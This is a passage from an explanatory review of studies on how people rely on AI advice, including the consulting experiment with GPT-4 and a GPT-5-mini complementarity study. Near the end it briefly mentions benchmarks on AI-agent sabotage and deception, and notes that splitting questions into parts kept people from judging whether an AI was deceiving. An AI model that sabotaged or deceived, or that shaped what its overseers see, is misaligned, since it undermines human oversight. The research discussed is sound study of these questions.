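Call workers also used the tool repeatedly over months, while participants in the experiments had only six to ten cases with an AI. Repeated use gives people a chance to learn an aid's weaknesses, but it can also make agreement routine. In the hospital records behind *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), radiologists agreed with an AI on 84.1% of the scans it flagged for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and on 97.2% of those it did not flag. These rates alone don't show whether the radiologists were right when they disagreed.

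The call workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read a family's records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool's introduction would be as good at correcting its errors, and suggest that these newer workers may need training in using the other records.

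## Language models, whose training distribution is unknown

Liu and colleagues knew that young defendants were out-of-distribution for their classifier because they had kept everyone under 25 out of its training data. An experimenter who uses a commercial language model can't do this, because companies don't publish the training data and outsiders can't retrain the model with part of it left out. The data include an enormous amount of text from the web, so a business case that looks unusual to a researcher may resemble thousands of documents the model learned from. The model is unlikely to have memorised the answers to newly written questions, but those questions may still be similar to ones in its training data.

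Researchers therefore compare tasks that a language model does well with tasks that it fails. This distinction is looser than the one between in-distribution and out-of-distribution cases, because a model can fail on familiar material. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models can miscount the letters in common words. Those words appear often in any large collection of text.

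Choosing tasks that the AI fails also limits what an experiment can measure. If the AI gets every case wrong, *a* is 0 in the formula for team accuracy, and the result depends only on how often people reject wrong answers. Such an experiment can't detect any accuracy people lose by rejecting good advice, which matters because a real shift usually leaves the AI right on many cases.

### Consultants with GPT-4 in 2023

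The best-known experiment of this type is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. It appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in *Organization Science* in 2026. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary of what AI can do, so two tasks that seem equally difficult to a person may fall on opposite sides of it.

The researchers worked with Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm, and 758 of its consultants took part. The AI was the April 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now several generations old. After a practice task without AI, the researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short set of videos and documents on writing good prompts.

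One group of 385 consultants did tasks inside the frontier. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to these tasks from simple prompts. The consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and worked through up to 18 steps, such as proposing ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. Business students who didn't know which consultants had used AI graded the answers from 1 to 10.

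The other 373 consultants had a task outside the frontier. They used a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to advise the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential to grow. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed the answer. The researchers revised the case over several rounds of pretests so that GPT-4 would struggle if a consultant only pasted in the instructions and materials.

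| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside: average quality | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Inside: share of the 18 steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Outside: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Outside: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Outside: coherence of the recommendation | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Inside the frontier, GPT-4 raised quality by about 30% without the training and 34% with it. Three specialists in shoe design later regraded the work and found slightly larger gains. Outside the frontier, consultants who could use GPT-4 were 14 to 25 percentage points less likely to give the right recommendation than those who couldn't. They did worse even though they were free to ignore GPT-4, the work was familiar and in a format that the firm also uses to interview job applicants, and their performance could affect their bonuses.

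The prompt training produced a small but statistically significant gain in quality inside the frontier. Outside it, the trained group was 10.6 points less accurate than the group with GPT-4 alone, but this difference was less certain (p = 0.08). The trained consultants also finished about five minutes sooner, which suggests that they did less checking. In *To Err Is AI!*, practice at finding an AI's mistakes made people rely on it less, even when it was right. In both experiments, training seems to have changed how much people relied on the AI without making them better at recognising when to rely on it.

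GPT-4 also made wrong recommendations more coherent, which would have given a manager less reason to question them. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher for coherence than those without it. The graders did not know the correct answer.

These results support only a few conclusions about reliance. The outside-the-frontier result comes from one case, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge, and they designed that case to mislead GPT-4. No consultant did both kinds of task, so the experiment can't show whether the same person relies on an AI differently when it is weaker. The researchers graded one set of tasks subjectively and the other as right or wrong, so the sizes of the gain and the loss can't be compared.

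Dell'Acqua and colleagues stress that the frontier of AI capability moves, so a new model may be able to do any given task that GPT-4 could not. The published version of their paper still reports results only for GPT-4. Those results are good evidence of how skilled people used an AI that misled them in 2023, but they provide little evidence of which business cases a 2026 model would get wrong.

### Errors on easy and hard tasks

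If people expect an AI to find the same tasks hard as they do, a mistake on an easy task should worry them more than a mistake on a hard one. Anthis and colleagues tested this with 577 US adults and a tool that generates diagrams from written instructions, controlling which diagrams came out wrong.

Participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and guessed each time whether it would succeed. They saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. The simplest was three boxes in a row, and the more complex had up to seven boxes and a fork. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams. Each success would earn them 50 cents. The computer drew a random price for each diagram, and participants whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the chance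 is worth.

The next table compares the average bids with the break-even price for someone who expects the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they saw. For example, a 90% chance of winning 50 cents is worth 45 cents.

| Failures in the ten examples | Average bid | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More failures led to significantly lower bids, as the researchers had predicted, but bids fell by only 6 cents while the break-even price fell by 20. People who had seen a fairly reliable tool bid far less than its record justified. Some of this caution was reasonable, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and might have doubted their ability, and some people dislike risk even with small sums.

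The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The difference was no larger among people who had seen several failures. However, failures on easy diagrams lowered people's general opinion of AI's usefulness more than failures on hard ones. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never followed news and stories about AI bid 9 cents less after five failures on easy diagrams than people who followed them more often.

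Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unusual pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. The examples ran in order of difficulty, which made either pattern easy to spot. The researchers propose an experiment in which failures depend on something less obvious, such as unusual characters in the labels. Such an experiment would be closer to a harmful distribution shift, where the feature that causes the errors may mean nothing to the user.

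Their measure of reliance also differs from the one in most earlier experiments. People bid before the tool produced anything, so a bid shows whether they wanted to use it, not whether they would have rejected a bad diagram. The main tests compare average bids over all eight diagrams, which can hide whether people learned when to use the tool, the behaviour that matters most on shifted cases. Suppose one participant learns that the tool fails on simple diagrams and bids 10 cents on those and 40 on complex ones, while another loses some confidence in it overall and bids 25 on everything. With equal numbers of simple and complex diagrams, both average 25 cents, although only the first has learned when to use the tool.

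### GPT-5-mini across nine datasets

The low-confidence questions mentioned in earlier sections come from a larger experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The researchers collected 1,886 questions from nine public datasets and gave them to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The model answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. At least three people answered each question without AI help, and the researchers used the majority answer of three.

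They then combined the two sets of answers with a rule. In one version, the people's answer replaced the model's only if the model's confidence was below one threshold and the people's confidence was above another. The researchers set the thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested the rule on the rest. They left out one dataset of factual questions, on which the model scored 98.3%. The table gives accuracy on the other 952 test questions.

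| Dataset | Type of question | People | GPT-5-mini | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Facts to look up | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| QuALITY | Long texts | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench | Mixed reasoning | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda | Deception | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
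| SHADE-Arena | Sabotage by an AI agent | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies | Deception | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All | | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The combination gained 0.4 points over the model alone, or about four questions out of 952. The researchers estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

The gain was small partly because the people and the model often got the same questions wrong. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, compared with about 15.5% if their errors had been independent. Someone who always knew whose answer to take would have scored about 78%, well above either alone, but the rule achieved almost none of that improvement.

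The model's confidence also gave the rule little useful information, because it was often about as high when the model was wrong as when it was right. On the three datasets about deception and sabotage, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. People and the model did make different kinds of errors, which a better rule might use. In Hidden Agenda, for instance, people noticed attempts at social manipulation while the model noticed technical threats.

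The researchers also tried two ways of helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. One was to show them the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised individual people's accuracy on those questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain was not significant. People tended to fix on the model's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

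The other method split each question into about nine smaller ones. People answered the ones the model was unsure about, and the model assembled the final answer. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5% on the QuALITY questions about long texts, though there were only 16 of them. It fell to zero on the deception and sabotage questions. The model had divided up the surface content of a conversation, such as advice about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the AI in it was behaving deceptively. Dividing the work this way can leave people unable to correct the AI, because the model decides what they see.

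### Agreement and disagreement with the small-model experiments

The consultants did worse with misleading advice than with none, as did the clinicians with biased models and the people who labelled hard corrupted photographs. The consultants resemble the clinicians more than the Allegheny call workers, because both consultants and clinicians had the information they needed and still made mistakes. People using GPT-5-mini did not lose accuracy on the questions it got wrong, but they saw two suggestions instead of one, and their unaided accuracy on the low-confidence questions was already low, so it had less room to fall.

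The overlap between people's errors and GPT-5-mini's fits the recidivism results, where people and a linear classifier made many of the same mistakes. GPT-5-mini's confidence was a much poorer guide to whether it was right than the classifiers' confidence was in the ImageNet-16H experiments, perhaps because most of those classifiers had been trained on the kind of noise they were tested on.

The consultants' result also differs from the average result in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which teams tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI alone. But one deliberately misleading case can't overturn an average over many experiments.

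None of these studies can show whether people override a language model more often on shifted cases, because none identifies which cases were shifted. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* warns that GPT-5-mini may even have seen the study's public questions during training, in which case some of the model's accuracy comes from memory and would not carry over to new questions.

A direct test would need a language model with published training data, so that researchers could search the data for cases similar to the test cases. They could more easily take an open model, train it further on one kind of document, and have the same people use it on that kind and on another. The original training data would still be unknown, but they would know which cases differed from the data in the last stage of training, and could compare how often people rejected the model's right and wrong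 answers on each kind of document.
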